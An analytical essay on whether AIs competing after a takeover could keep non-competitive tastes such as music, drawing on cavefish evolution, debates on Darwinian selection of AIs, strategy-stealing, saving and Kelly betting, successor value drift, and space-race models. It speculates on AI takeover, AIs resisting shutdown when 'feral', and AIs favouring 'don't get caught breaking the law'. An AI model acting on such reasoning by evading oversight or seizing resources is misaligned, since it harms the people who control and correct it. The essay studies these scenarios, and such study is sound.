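The Mexican tetra is a river fish with eyes, but some populations live in caves, where eyes are useless, and have lost them. In *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015) measured how much energy the eyes and the visual part of the brain use in fish that can see. Vision took 15 per cent of resting energy use in a one-gram fish but 5 per cent in an 8.5-gram fish, because the eyes and brain make up less of a larger body. They conclude that losing vision saved the cave fish a substantial amount of energy, especially when they were young.

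This resembles the composer's problem, since an eye in total darkness uses a good deal of energy and provides no benefit. According to *The nature and distribution of putative non-functional alleles*, a genetic study of the species, most recent research dates the cave populations to between 20,000 and 200,000 years ago. But using 15 per cent less energy at rest doesn't mean having 15 per cent more offspring, so the measurement doesn't give a value for c.

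It is also uncertain how much of the loss is due to selection. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023) review the evidence in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* and think that selection and the buildup of neutral mutations probably both contributed. Selection could favor saving energy, or genes that shrink the eyes while improving other senses. But mutations that damage the eyes do no harm in the dark, so they can accumulate even if blindness brings no advantage. The energy explanation also has weaknesses. Cavefish embryos still begin to grow eyes, which later degenerate, so any saving probably comes from not having to maintain them. Charles Breder, who spent years observing the fish, also doubted that they were short of food.

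AIs can correct copying errors, so their taste for music wouldn't fade just because nothing rewarded it, as a cavefish's eyes might. Selection could still remove it. Cavefish can't resist selection, because they don't know they are losing their eyes and can't choose what their offspring inherit.

Newcomers can also slow the loss of a trait. Sighted fish from the surface sometimes enter the caves and breed there. Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues (2017), in *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish*, modelled this and calculated how strong selection for blindness has to be to overcome the supply of genes for sight. Something similar could happen among AIs if somebody kept training new ones on human text and some of them acquired a taste for music. Competition would then have to remove AIs with that taste faster than new ones arrived.

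### Does Darwinian reasoning apply to designed minds?

Hendrycks thinks selection will shape AIs even though they, unlike fish, might design their offspring. He is writing mainly about AIs that companies and armed forces build while humans are still in charge, and he argues that competition will favour AIs that are selfish towards humans. For example, an AI that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks the law, so it will usually do better and more firms will copy it. Much of his reasoning would apply to any trait that makes an agent less competitive, though he is not writing about play or art.

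Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), a reply to Hendrycks, accepts that AIs may meet Lewontin's conditions but argues that far too little follows from this. Dogs meet them too, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by refusing to breed from aggressive ones. The traits that selection produces therefore depend on who does the selecting. So far humans decide which AIs to release and which to scrap, so AIs are domesticated in the sense that humans control their reproduction. The paper adds that domesticated AIs aren't necessarily safe, since an army could breed AIs for killing.

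Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding, and doubts that the distinction between artificial and natural selection is useful here, because a company that must choose the most competitive AI or lose its market has little choice. Boudry and Friederich answer that commercial competition hasn't made flying or nuclear power more dangerous. Airlines compete partly on safety because passengers and regulators insist on it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the costs contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

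After a takeover, no humans would be breeding AIs or making demands of them as customers or regulators. Boudry and Friederich largely agree with Hendrycks about what would happen then. They expect selection to produce AIs that strive for dominance and resist being switched off if AIs "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for processors and money over many generations. Both sides also accept that software can evolve. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry writes that Darwinian selection works as well in computers as in living things.

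But Boudry and Friederich also think that AIs free of human control might plan their own development rather than evolve blindly. They see little reason why minds far superior to ours would leave it to a process as clumsy as natural selection. They think this trend has already begun, since humans control the breeding of farm animals and have lowered their own birth rates.

This reply works much better for a single AI than for a world of rivals. The composer can plan its successors with perfect foresight and ensure that they all love music, but it cannot control what its rivals build. If its successors give up a tenth of their growth, they will fall behind as the formula predicts, because the formula holds whether or not anyone plans ahead. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that market competition can produce results that none of the competitors intended. The fall in birth rates is also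 weak evidence of lasting control if Bostrom is right that it reflects a temporary mismatch between human dispositions and modern conditions.

The argument about inheritance is stronger. In technology, ideas spread sideways between designs, and engineers sometimes replace a design completely instead of adjusting it. Both weaken the link between ancestors and descendants. Sideways copying would let the composer adopt its rival's better factories within days, though it would still be spending resources on music. Copying would help the composer more if tastes spread the same way. A rival might come to like music after hearing some, as people do, and if enough rivals did, music could spread even while composers grew more slowly.

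Unlike a fish, the composer can also use foresight to build successors that still love music but put off composing until it no longer slows them down.

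## Competing first and enjoying later

An AI that wants to compose music can put off composing until the competition is over, and meanwhile build the same factories and defences as its rival and make as many copies of itself. The strategy-stealing assumption is the claim that agents can generally match their rivals in this way, so their values don't put them at a disadvantage in gaining resources.

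### Copying the rival

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then play that strategy too, because an extra mark on the board never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so there is no such strategy.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applies the idea to humans and AIs. He assumes that whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one. This strategy would gain the humans about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can decide how to use later. If so, humans who start with 99 per cent of the world's resources should end up with about 99 per cent of the long-run influence.

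Christiano also lists ways the assumption could fail. The main one is that people may be able to build powerful AIs but not make them pursue human aims, which would give an unaligned AI strategies that people can't copy. Also, people who care more about the present than the future will use up some of what they own, which Christiano thinks gives an AI that cares more about the long term a one-time advantage. In the comments, the cryptographer Wei Dai objects that even a one-time advantage could lose humanity much of the universe's potential value. Christiano replies that he does worry about people neglecting the long-term future. He adds that the assumption could also fail if people hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

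Some of these difficulties disappear between the composer and its rival. Dai points out that humans may be unable to copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. The composer doesn't have this problem, because it is as capable as its rival. It also doesn't need another AI to act for it, at least until it builds a successor.

Impatience remains a difficulty, and it does more than one-time damage if the urge to compose returns every year.

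### Which drives can wait

Suppose the composer wants as much music as possible to exist eventually and doesn't mind when. If its resources double every year, waiting ten years lets it make about a thousand times as much, so it would wait even without rivals. An agent that values later music somewhat less will also wait, as long as its resources grow faster than that value falls with delay.

The agent will be less willing to wait if a second symphony in the same year is worth less to it than the first, because it then does better to spread its composing over time. In a case economists often use, each doubling of a year's music budget adds the same amount of value, and the agent counts next year's music at a fraction β of this year's. Its best plan is then to keep a fraction β of its wealth every year and spend the rest, so with β at 0.99 it spends 1 per cent. The rate of return doesn't change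 this plan. Higher returns make waiting more rewarding, but they also make the agent richer later, when extra music adds less value, and the two effects cancel out.

Some desires can't be postponed indefinitely. An AI that wants to decipher Etruscan can return to the inscriptions in a million years if someone preserves them, but one that wants to study a coral reef has to do so before another AI builds a power station there. An AI that wants to play a game with a particular companion has to do so while the companion still exists. Even an AI that can't bear a century without music might need only one song in that time.

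An urge to play now is harder to postpone. An agent can have the urge and still see that acting on it would be unwise, as a dieter can want cake, but resisting takes attention and sometimes fails. An AI might have better options than a dieter, such as playing on a spare processor or deleting the urge and leaving instructions to restore it later. These could keep the disadvantage small, but a rival without the urge needs no such precautions, and an agent that deleted its urge would have to trust whoever was in charge later to follow the instructions.

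Training on human text could produce either kind of drive. People sometimes plant oaks or endow orchestras for later generations, but far more often they hum while cooking. If language models pick up human traits, as Marks and colleagues propose, they will probably also want music and play mostly in the present. Later training seems likely to reinforce this, because developers mostly score a model on what it does within a conversation or a task and have little occasion to reward preferences about the distant future. The models in Szeider's experiment started their projects as soon as they were free to, but they had nothing to gain by waiting.

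However, the AIs that end up in control may not be typical. Seizing power takes planning and the benefits come late, so an AI with aims for the distant future has more reason to attempt it than one that cares only about the present conversation. Goals that can be met later might therefore be more common among AIs that have taken over than among AIs in general. That doesn't mean music would be one of those goals, since an AI might plan its factories centuries ahead but have only a passing urge to make music.

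### The most patient saver

Economists have studied a similar contest among savers. Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that the most patient households would end up owning all the capital, and in 1980 Robert Becker proved a version of this in which everyone else lives on wages. Lawrence Blume and David Easley later studied economies of limited size in which people can insure against any risk. They showed that among people who forecast equally well, only the most patient keep a share of the wealth in the long run.

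A small difference in patience can eventually produce a large difference in wealth. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth and earn the same return, but one keeps 99 per cent of its wealth each period and the other keeps 98 per cent. The ratio of the first agent's wealth to the second's grows by a factor of 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01, per period. After 700 periods, the ratio is about 1,200 to 1.

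The return doesn't affect that ratio, but it determines whether the less patient agent gets richer or poorer. If both agents earn 5 per cent per period, the less patient one grows its wealth nearly 500 million times over, but if they earn 1.5 per cent, it ends up with about a fortieth of its original wealth.

Selection here favours patience, whatever the agents finally spend their wealth on. If one agent is saving for an enormous opera and the other spends 2 per cent of its wealth each period on weapons tests that it enjoys, the agent saving for the opera wins.

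The result depends on how long the contest lasts. Suppose a period is a year. If resources double every week, they grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in fifteen months, and the less patient agent falls only about 1 per cent behind. If they double every twenty years, the same growth takes 1,300 years, and the more patient agent ends up with more than 500,000 times as much as the other. An agent that spends a fixed share of its wealth each year therefore loses less ground when growth is fast.

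Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), apply this reasoning to human owners and their heirs in an economy where machines can do all the work. In today's economy, they argue, accumulating capital tends to correct the inequality it causes. Extra hammers are worth little without extra workers to use them, so when the rich save more, returns on capital fall and wages rise. Once robots can replace workers, this correction stops. Without strong redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to people who started out richest, saved the most, invested for long-run growth and could commit themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. In Becker's model, impatient people at least have their wages. In a fully automated economy, an owner who splurges has no wages to rebuild from, and Trammell and Patel think that neither the owner nor the heirs could ever catch up.

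One reader objected in the comments that AIs would probably end up owning the capital, because they would know more about which new kinds were worth having. After a takeover, this would change who the savers were but not the arithmetic of saving. A more serious problem is that savers might not be able to keep their savings. Trammell and Patel note that large wars can reset inequality. Among AIs with no common authority, a patient saver might be robbed.

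Attitudes to risk also matter. The Kelly rule, a formula from investment theory, gives the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of an investor's wealth. Trammell and Patel explain that investors who roughly follow the rule will almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities. Suppose a venture is equally likely to triple the stake or wipe it out. An investor who stakes everything each time has the highest average wealth, but about a one in a thousand chance of surviving ten rounds. An investor who follows the Kelly rule stakes a quarter of its wealth each time, and its wealth typically grows by about 6 per cent a round.

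This could be a problem for the composer even if it is perfectly patient. If it always values twice as much music twice as highly, it will want to bet everything it has. It could follow the Kelly rule instead, but then it would get less music on average. So its values may put it at a disadvantage before it has spent anything on music.

### Successors that still want music

If competition rewards better minds, the composer will have to replace itself many times before it can safely compose, and each time it must make sure that the new version still wants music. An AI that only cares whether its successors are powerful can skip this check and release each new design as soon as it works. If the composer skips the check too, its successors may no longer want music.

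Suppose the composer redesigns itself a hundred times, and each redesign has a 1 per cent chance of destroying its taste for music if nobody checks. The taste then has a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Suppose also that checking removes the risk but lowers the composer's growth rate by 1 per cent, while the rival grows by a factor of 10²⁰. The composer ends up with 63 per cent as much as its rival and still wants music, so checking is worthwhile. If checking lowers its growth rate by 10 per cent, it ends up with only 1 per cent as much as its rival, and would do better not to check.

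Value drift (unintended change in what an agent or its successors finally want) can happen without a redesign. Learning alone may change what the composer wants, so it might avoid some new ideas, as some religious people avoid books that could weaken their faith. It might also hesitate to send copies to places too distant to supervise. States have faced the same problem with colonies, some of which broke away and became very powerful. An agent that doesn't mind such changes can explore and spread more freely.

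Still, an agent can be too careless for its own success, because more agents of its kind will exist in future if its successors resemble it closely. Competition would probably favour a moderate amount of care, and less when unclaimed resources are plentiful and new designs are unfamiliar, because speed then helps most and checking is hardest.

Exact copying avoids most of the problem, because it can be made reliable with few resources. Suppose an AI keeps three copies of its code, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong between checks. If the AI goes by the majority, the chance that it gets a particular bit wrong is about three in a trillion. If it also keeps the copies far apart, a local disaster won't destroy them all.

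In *AGI and Lock-in* (dated October 2022 on Forethought's *Carl Shulman* page), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions built on advanced AI could use digital storage and error correction to keep detailed values stable for an extremely long time. They say only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could then interrupt these institutions.

An AI designing a smarter successor might struggle to pass on its goals. Today's language models have no separate file of goals that stays unchanged by learning and could be copied into each new version. Their skills and any preferences they have are spread through the same billions of numbers, which a new design may arrange quite differently. Even if there were such a file, a smarter mind might interpret it differently from the mind that wrote it.

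The composer could keep a frozen copy of itself and let that copy approve or reject each new design. But the copy would be less intelligent than the minds it was judging, so it might reject good designs or accept bad ones. Dai similarly argues that an AI that respects its human supervisor's mistakes will do worse than one that doesn't. Having each generation examine only the next might help, because the gap in ability would be smaller, but small errors could still add up over many generations.

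Postponement makes it even harder to check whether a successor cares about music, because one that is putting music off until the competition ends behaves just like one that doesn't care about it. The composer can't learn much by offering the successor free computing power, because a patient music lover would use that to compete too. It could fake the end of the competition and see whether the successor started composing, but a successor clever enough to be worth building might realize the competition wasn't over. A reliable way to read a mind's preferences from its inner workings would solve the problem, but nobody yet has one for large language models.

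*AGI and Lock-in* gives more support to the idea that a single ruler could keep its values than to the idea that the composer could. For an AI with rivals, the exception for intelligent action covers many threats, including any attack by those rivals. The composer also has to preserve its values using few enough resources to keep up with agents that don't try to preserve theirs.

However, an AI that wants titanium cubes has the same handicap, because it has to check its successors too. Only agents that don't care about their successors' values have this advantage over the composer. The handicap may also be temporary. If designs eventually stop improving, every successor can be an exact copy and checking will take almost no effort. Before then, agents that don't care what their successors value may produce all sorts of successors, perhaps including some that love music.

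### Handicaps that come with the taste

Carlsmith, writing mainly about good values in general, lists other ways an agent's values could stop it from copying a rival's strategy. An agent may refuse to lie or steal. The winning strategy may require suffering or tyranny that it can't accept. It may have to protect something fragile, such as human bodies. Others may be harder to persuade of its values, or it may lose time thinking carefully about what it ought to do.

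A love of music doesn't cause these handicaps, but an AI could have both. An AI that learned to love music from human text may well have learned some scruples from the same text, and if it loses to other AIs because it won't lie, its love of music is lost with it.

The composer may also object to what it would have to do to win. If it believes that every mind should have time to play, it can't regard a century of unbroken work by a billion of its copies as harmless preparation, because that is exactly the kind of life it wants to prevent. It could try building workers that have no wish to play, but that would fill the world with minds unlike those it values.

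An attachment to particular things gives rivals something to threaten. If the composer loves one concert hall, a rival can demand factories in exchange for leaving the hall alone. Rivals have no such leverage over a composer that only plans to write music someday. If other AIs came to like music more readily than titanium cubes, the composer would also gain allies that a cube maker couldn't.

### When later never comes

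An agent that postpones enjoyment must also stop waiting at some point. Suppose the composer's resources double every year and it doesn't care when the music is made. It can always make twice as much by waiting one more year. If growth never ended, it would wait forever and never make any music, even though each decision to wait would seem right by its own standards. In practice, growth must slow when unclaimed resources run out, and then there is less to gain by waiting.

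An AI that wants to compose music may still have to wait until it is safe to do so. If each AI must put as much into weapons as its neighbours do, the first to divert a tenth of its resources to music becomes the easiest target. This could still be true after a million years. Setting a date to begin composing doesn't help, because rivals can prepare for it. The composer needs to be able to defend itself with fewer resources, for example with fortifications that would hold even after it diverted a tenth of its resources to music.

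Waiting is risky, because a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed each year would leave the composer only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. That risk is worth taking while the composer's resources double every year. Once growth stops, the risk is a reason to compose immediately, unless doing so would make an attack more likely.

A long wait could also change what the composer wants. If it favours the copies that expand fastest and trains later copies on their records, copies that want growth for its own sake may gradually replace those that want growth as a means to music. The composer could guard against this by making a little music all along, which would show whether it still had the taste for it. If it spent 0.01 per cent of its wealth on music each period, it would be about 7 per cent poorer after 700 periods than if it had spent nothing on music. After 100,000 periods, it would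 have less than a twenty-thousandth of the wealth it would otherwise have had.

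## Agents that want only growth, and the race for space

An AI that puts off composing music until competition for resources ends may wait a long time, because there are billions of other stars to compete for. Machines can travel to them more easily than people can, so a race for space could soon follow a takeover. If the composer lost that race even by a small margin, it could find that rivals already owned every star it reached. It might also face a growth-only agent, whose final aim is to expand and consume resources. Such an agent isn't saving resources to make music later, so it may be willing to use up things the composer wants to keep.

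### The moving frontier

Astronomers see no sign of aliens, although the universe is old enough for some to have spread across it. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asked what a spreading civilisation would leave behind, and whether it could look like the empty space around us. His colonists could be aliens or the descendants of humans. The model doesn't depend on their being biological, so it applies to AIs with little change.

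The colonists travel as "seeds", craft that carry whatever they need to start a colony. A seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star with its planets, and builds an economy from the materials there. The colony then launches its own seeds towards oases further out. Most seeds break down or hit something on the way.

The speed of the frontier depends on how long colonists stop as well as how fast they fly. If seeds fly a distance x at speed v, and each colony grows for a time s before launching, the colonists advance at an average speed of:

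w = x / (s + x/v)

A shorter stop raises w, but the colony has fewer resources and launches fewer seeds. A longer flight also raises w, but fewer seeds survive it. If a colony launches N seeds and one in A survives, it founds N/A new colonies on average. The line dies out if that number stays below one.

If each colony founds more than one other on average, colonists can launch earlier and still multiply. Where each colony founds two others, a group that launches a little earlier might found 1.9 and pull ahead of the rest. Its descendants become the new frontier, until a group that launches even earlier overtakes them. Hanson concludes that this stops only when, on average, just one seed from each frontier colony survives to found another. Colonists with slower methods may still exist behind the frontier.

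Suppose seeds fly ten light-years at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years, and each new colony grows for 20 years before launching its own. The frontier then advances at a quarter of the speed of light. If one AI's colonies also make music, and this delays each launch by two years, its frontier advances about 5 per cent more slowly and is about 1,200 light-years behind after 100,000 years. If two AIs differ only in how fast they grow, one that grows 5 per cent more slowly is still half as big as a rival that has grown a millionfold. In the race for space, the faster AI reaches every new star first.

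The result holds only if nobody can enforce a claim to a star before reaching it, so that the first arrival gets it, and if technology has stopped improving. Colonists must also differ in what they want, pass their preferences on to later colonies and be free to act on them, and the race must last for many generations of colonies. Hanson says these aren't the only reasonable assumptions, though people who write about aliens often make them.

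Colonists at the frontier use only the resources that help them grow quickly. Collecting most of a star's light or mining the star itself may take too long, so they move on. Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind hurry after the front instead of settling down, so the region behind it is quiet and largely unused. He doesn't estimate what fraction of all resources the colonists consume, and his equations allow it to be less than a millionth.

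An AI that wanted to make music and didn't mind arriving late could do well on what the first colonists left behind. Hanson mentions that slower waves of colonists with different preferences might follow the first, though he doesn't model them carefully. A second wave that started from the same place and moved at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would cover about half as much space in the same time.

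### Colonists who stay behind

Hanson's 2008 book chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* describes life at the frontier a million years from now. He expects few luxuries there, because colonists who spent much on them would have fallen behind long before then. He sees at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants.

The chapter also considers colonists who stay behind. A colony may not use up quite everything when it launches its seeds, and a few colonists may remain, giving up on the frontier to develop the star they have. This slows the seeds so little that selection opposes it only weakly. Even if colonists stayed at only a few stars, they could eventually send out seeds and fill the abandoned region around them.

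Competition at the frontier doesn't determine how these colonists live. Hanson calls their strategies "somewhat arbitrary", so they might spend a billion years on music or on some peculiar kind of symmetry. But they have to descend from colonists who were once at the frontier, because he expects the first to settle a star to be able to keep it, and composers who were 1,200 light-years behind would find the stars taken. If a taste for music survived thousands of generations of hard travel, the travelers could leave composers at every stop.

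### Racing now and composing at the end

The composer could send out seeds with an instruction to race until there is nothing left to claim, and then compose. To build a colony, a seed needs an AI, star maps and a huge library of designs. The instruction might add a billionth to this data, which makes up only a small part of the seed's mass. If the extra mass slows the seed by one part in a trillion, it will be 0.01 light-years behind when a rival has travelled 10 billion light-years. A lucky choice of route would matter far more. These figures are guesses, but even a slowdown a hundred times greater would leave the seed only one light-year behind.

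The race for space has an end, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies recede too fast for anything to catch them. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, puts the limit for a traveller at the speed of light at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light-years. Even a difference of a trillionth would matter if the race went on forever, but once colonists have claimed everything within reach, going faster gains them nothing more.

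The shape of the territory also helps the composer. About half the volume of a sphere lies in the outer fifth of its radius, so about half of the reachable stars are near the limit of reach. A colony there has no further stars to send seeds to, so it has no reason to burn resources for speed. The composer could race as wastefully as its rivals for four-fifths of the distance and still have about half of its stars left to use.

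Hanson accepts that colonists could start using their stars for other purposes once they were too far behind the frontier to affect it. But he says that agents who plan to do this must control a large part of the frontier at the outset and compete as hard as everyone else until they fall behind it, which takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Those qualities may be easier to engineer into a seed than to find in a person, but the colonies would still have to obey the instruction to change purposes after billions of years of racing.

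A copying error could also delete a colony's instruction to stop expanding. The colony would gain almost no speed, since the instruction weighed almost nothing, but it would keep launching seeds while its neighbours settled down, and its descendants could spread through any unclaimed space. Error correction makes this rare, especially if, as Hanson assumes, technology has stopped improving and colonists never need to redesign themselves.

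### How much speed costs

Burning resources gives a growth-only agent an advantage in a race only if it makes the agent faster. Sandberg calculates how much speed a civilisation can buy. Suppose it sets aside a mass R for launching probes. It makes probes out of a fraction f of this mass and converts the rest perfectly into energy to accelerate them. The available energy is (1 − f)Rc², where c is now the speed of light. Accelerating the probes takes (γ − 1)fRc², where γ is the ratio of a moving probe's total energy to its energy at rest. Setting the two equal gives γ = 1/f, and a speed of:

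v = c√(1 − f²)

The table shows what this means for a journey of 10,000 light-years, ignoring the time needed to speed up and slow down.

| Share of launch mass burned | Speed (fraction of light speed) | Years to travel 10,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44 | 22,900 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 11,500 |
| 90% | 0.995 | 10,050 |
| 99% | 0.99995 | 10,000.5 |

Burning half of the mass instead of a tenth saves more than 11,000 years, but burning 99 per cent instead of 90 saves only about 50 years.

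Other limits make extreme speed unattractive. A probe has to carry fuel for braking, so even with a perfect rocket it must set out with 3.7 times the mass of its payload at a γ of 2, and 19.9 times at a γ of 10. Dust grains can destroy a fast probe, and the thin gas between the stars acts on it like a beam of radiation. Sandberg calculates that a cube one metre across would heat to the melting point of iron at a γ of about 12.

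Sandberg estimates that an agent could use one solar system's worth of mass to send at least 5,000 tonnes of probes towards each of 10²² stars at about 96 per cent of the speed of light. He concludes that powering the expansion takes a very small share of the resources it reaches. If he is right, the composer can travel almost as fast as a growth-only agent and keep nearly all of those resources for music.

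Starting resources may matter more than tastes. If two groups have the same technology and can see each other's plans, the richer one wins, because it can send the same probes to the same places slightly faster. In one of Sandberg's examples, however, a rich group flies straight to a destination 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group would need 361 years to fly there directly, but can arrive in 214 by first gathering material from nearby stars. The rich group would have won if it had also gathered material first.

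The number of generations over which selection can act depends on how far a single probe can fly. Hanson assumes that no probe can cross a million light-years quickly and reliably in one voyage. His colonists therefore stop often, and travelling 10 billion light-years in hops of ten would take a billion generations. Sandberg draws on an earlier model in which probes fly directly to other galaxies, so a taste for music would have to survive only a few stops.

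Sandberg allows that a race could still become wasteful once every group has reached the maximum speed. A group can then improve its chances only by sending more probes, like a gambler buying more lottery tickets, which could use up any amount of material.

### A rival that doesn't mind the waste

Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, imagines an agent that arrives in a new galaxy and burns it to reach the next one perhaps 1 per cent faster. Even an AI that wanted titanium cubes would think this was crazy, because it needs the galaxy to make cubes, but an agent that wanted only growth would do it. The composer can copy this method only by destroying the resources it was competing for, so the strategy-stealing assumption fails. Carlsmith calls such agents "locusts", though during the talk he came to regret the name because it makes them sound like pests. He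 asks whether good values can compete, but the composer has the same problem, because it also wants the resources for something other than growth.

A simple contest shows how much the composer could lose. Two AIs each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second one, which they divide in proportion to what each of them burns. If the composer burns a and its rival burns b, measured in galaxies, the composer ends up with:

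(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)

If the rival makes titanium cubes, it faces the same choice, and each AI does best to burn a quarter of the first galaxy. Together they destroy half of it, and each ends up with three-quarters of a galaxy. If they had shared the second galaxy without a fight, each would have had the equivalent of a whole galaxy.

A growth-only rival burns its entire half of the first galaxy. The composer does best by burning about 0.21 of that galaxy, which leaves it with 0.29 of the first galaxy and wins it 0.29 of the second, or about 0.59 in all. The rival gets the remaining 0.71 of the second galaxy. If the composer matched the rival by burning everything, it would end up with only 0.5.

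These losses depend on the assumption that burning more resources always wins more space. Sandberg's calculation suggests that burning more adds little speed once probes are travelling close to the speed of light. The assumption could still hold if the extra resources go into more probes or into warships. Carlsmith says whether it does depends on the physics of space settlement, in which he isn't an expert.

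He also admits that his example is "a little cheat-sy", because he can search all possible values for the ones that do best against his own. The AIs that actually take over might include no growth-only agents. But Carlsmith sees some pressure towards such values, since agents that come to value power or growth for its own sake may gain a competitive advantage. An AI that wanted both music and expansion for their own sakes would be willing to burn somewhat more than the composer. It might still accept a pact to burn less, which a growth-only agent would have no reason to do.

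### Whether a star can be defended

If an AI that composes music can defend the stars it reaches, a rival that wants only growth may take more territory but can't stop it from composing. If it can't defend them, it has to match the rival's weapons as well as its speed of expansion, perhaps forever. Carlsmith adds that such a rival would not want to limit an arms race.

Sandberg assumes that nobody can take resources that someone else has claimed. A civilisation that can convert matter into energy could destroy its own star system before an invader could take it, so the invader would have wasted its effort. Sandberg notes that this threat deters only invaders that want the resources. It should deter a growth-only agent that wants to consume the star itself. But an agent that wants resources burned, no matter who burns them, would have a reason to invade, because the destruction would give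 it what it wants. Carrying out the threat would also end the composer's music there.

Hanson thinks that because travel takes so many resources, even a moderately developed colony could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need to have a good chance of taking it. He makes an exception for long-range weapons, which might use few resources to destroy a colony but wouldn't capture anything. Destroying the colony would be enough for an attacker that only wanted to remove a competitor.

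Distance helps the defender in another way. An attacker 100 light-years away sees its target as it was a century ago, and its weapons need at least another century to arrive. The defender can use that time to move equipment or build shields. But the attacker can choose where to strike. If it aims the output of a hundred stars at a colony around a single star, the colony needs a hundredfold defensive advantage to hold out alone.

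Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him that war in space favours the defender. In the online discussion of his talk, one commenter put the probability at about 80 per cent, because a small share of a distant star's resources might be enough to protect it. The commenter therefore guessed that if growth-only agents were left unchecked, the future would lose about 20 per cent of its value on average. That estimate seems to assume that all the value is lost if attackers have the advantage and none is lost if defenders do. The commenter also had a doubt, because the most efficient giant structures might be unable to dodge incoming fire. A safe colony would then have to use less efficient ones, which would leave fewer resources for music.

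Another danger is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a different state that would destroy everything as it spread. The same commenter guessed, based on what well-informed people had said, that there was about a 40 per cent chance that agents in our universe could cause it. Like the other figures, this is a personal estimate. Nobody would gain resources from vacuum decay, but if it is possible, an agent with few resources might be able to start it, and defending individual stars would not help.

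### What a growth-only world would contain

If the composer loses and agents that want only growth take everything, Carlsmith thinks the result may be less bleak than the "grey goo" people sometimes picture, a mass of mindless copying machines. Agents that compete for galaxies have to build spacecraft and solve new problems, so they would probably be extremely intelligent and keep learning. When an audience member suggested that something much simpler might spread just as well, he agreed that this was possible, but thought that strong competition would eventually require intelligence.

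Consciousness might survive as a by-product. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, a world of growth-only agents would contain a great deal of consciousness, but nobody knows whether all such minds are conscious. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure. He considers whether beauty comes from things working well, as it might in a gazelle, but he doesn't find missiles very beautiful. Agents might find cooperation useful, but that wouldn't give the strong a reason to be kind to the weak. The world might also be varied, with strategies that keep changing as they do in an ecosystem, whereas an AI that made titanium cubes would fill space with identical objects. There would still be wars. Carlsmith thinks such a world could easily be so bad that the best futures would need limits on such agents, despite the dangers of that much control.

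A growth-only agent might learn more physics than any human scientist, but it would be curious only because knowledge helps it grow. This world might have plenty to like for someone who cares that the knowledge exists, but possibly nothing for someone who wants minds to love learning.

Hanson says his attitude to the frontier he describes depends on the realistic alternatives. He thinks its inhabitants could find value and happiness in a hard life that seemed normal to them. He accepts that competition will go on changing what his descendants value, as it shaped what people value now. If they communicated mainly by text, for example, they might lose interest in music but enjoy other forms of art, which he doesn't think would be so terrible. But he expects them eventually to value reproduction directly. If they wanted nothing else for its own sake, they would make art only when it helped them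 reproduce.

One rough guess is that a future run by AIs under continuing competition would be worth a tenth as much as one in which humans stayed in control. This guess assumes that such AIs would have varied and changing values, like an alien species, and that the burden of checking successors would put agents fanatically devoted to making cubes at a disadvantage. No calculation supports the figure, which estimates moral value rather than how much play would survive. The future could be worth more than that if play and inquiry helped AIs compete.

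## Drives that may pay for themselves

Competition produced humans, who play, make music and ask questions with no practical use. Beren Millidge builds much of his December 2025 talk on this fact. Human ancestors faced harsh competition for nearly all of their history, and Millidge thinks human values came out of it, whereas Alexander expects harsh competition among AIs to strip away whatever people value. If play and curiosity once helped animals survive, they might help AIs too. An AI that dropped them would then gain no advantage over one that kept them.

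### How competition could produce play

Millidge regards curiosity and play as simple drives to explore. An animal that enjoys trying new things will sometimes find something better than what has worked before. He traces affection and friendship to cooperation. A group that works together can usually defeat the same number of individuals fighting alone, so traits that hold groups together tend to spread. Anger makes members punish cheats. Even envy is useful, because it turns the others against anyone becoming too powerful to restrain. Many mammals have versions of these drives, and cooperation has evolved independently many times, so Millidge thinks a society of AIs might develop something similar.

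He also argues that competition doesn't make everyone alike. Plankton compete fiercely for the same sunlight in much the same water, yet no single species has displaced the rest. One reason is that an organism has limited energy and can't be best at everything. Another is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, while rare species with different strategies are spared. Millidge compares this to a coalition forming against a would-be dictator.

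This gives the composer only a little hope. If most AIs ran on similar designs, attackers would prepare for those designs, and a composer with an unusual mind might be hard to attack. But an equally unusual AI with no taste for music would be just as hard to attack and would have more resources to invest. As Millidge admits, plankton presumably have no values, so their variety shows only that competition can preserve differences, not that it would preserve play.

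Alexander thinks that slack, the spare resources that let a creature do something other than compete, leaves room for art. Millidge disagrees. He thinks slack mostly lets traits drift at random, which rarely leads to anything people would value. That may be true of animals, whose genes mutate, but an AI that copies itself exactly wouldn't drift in this way. If it already wanted music, it could use its slack for that.

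### The conditions for cooperation

According to Millidge, cooperative values evolve only when agents are roughly equal in power, so that several together can restrain any one of them. The agents must also have something to gain from each other, be able to communicate, meet repeatedly, and remember how they treated each other.

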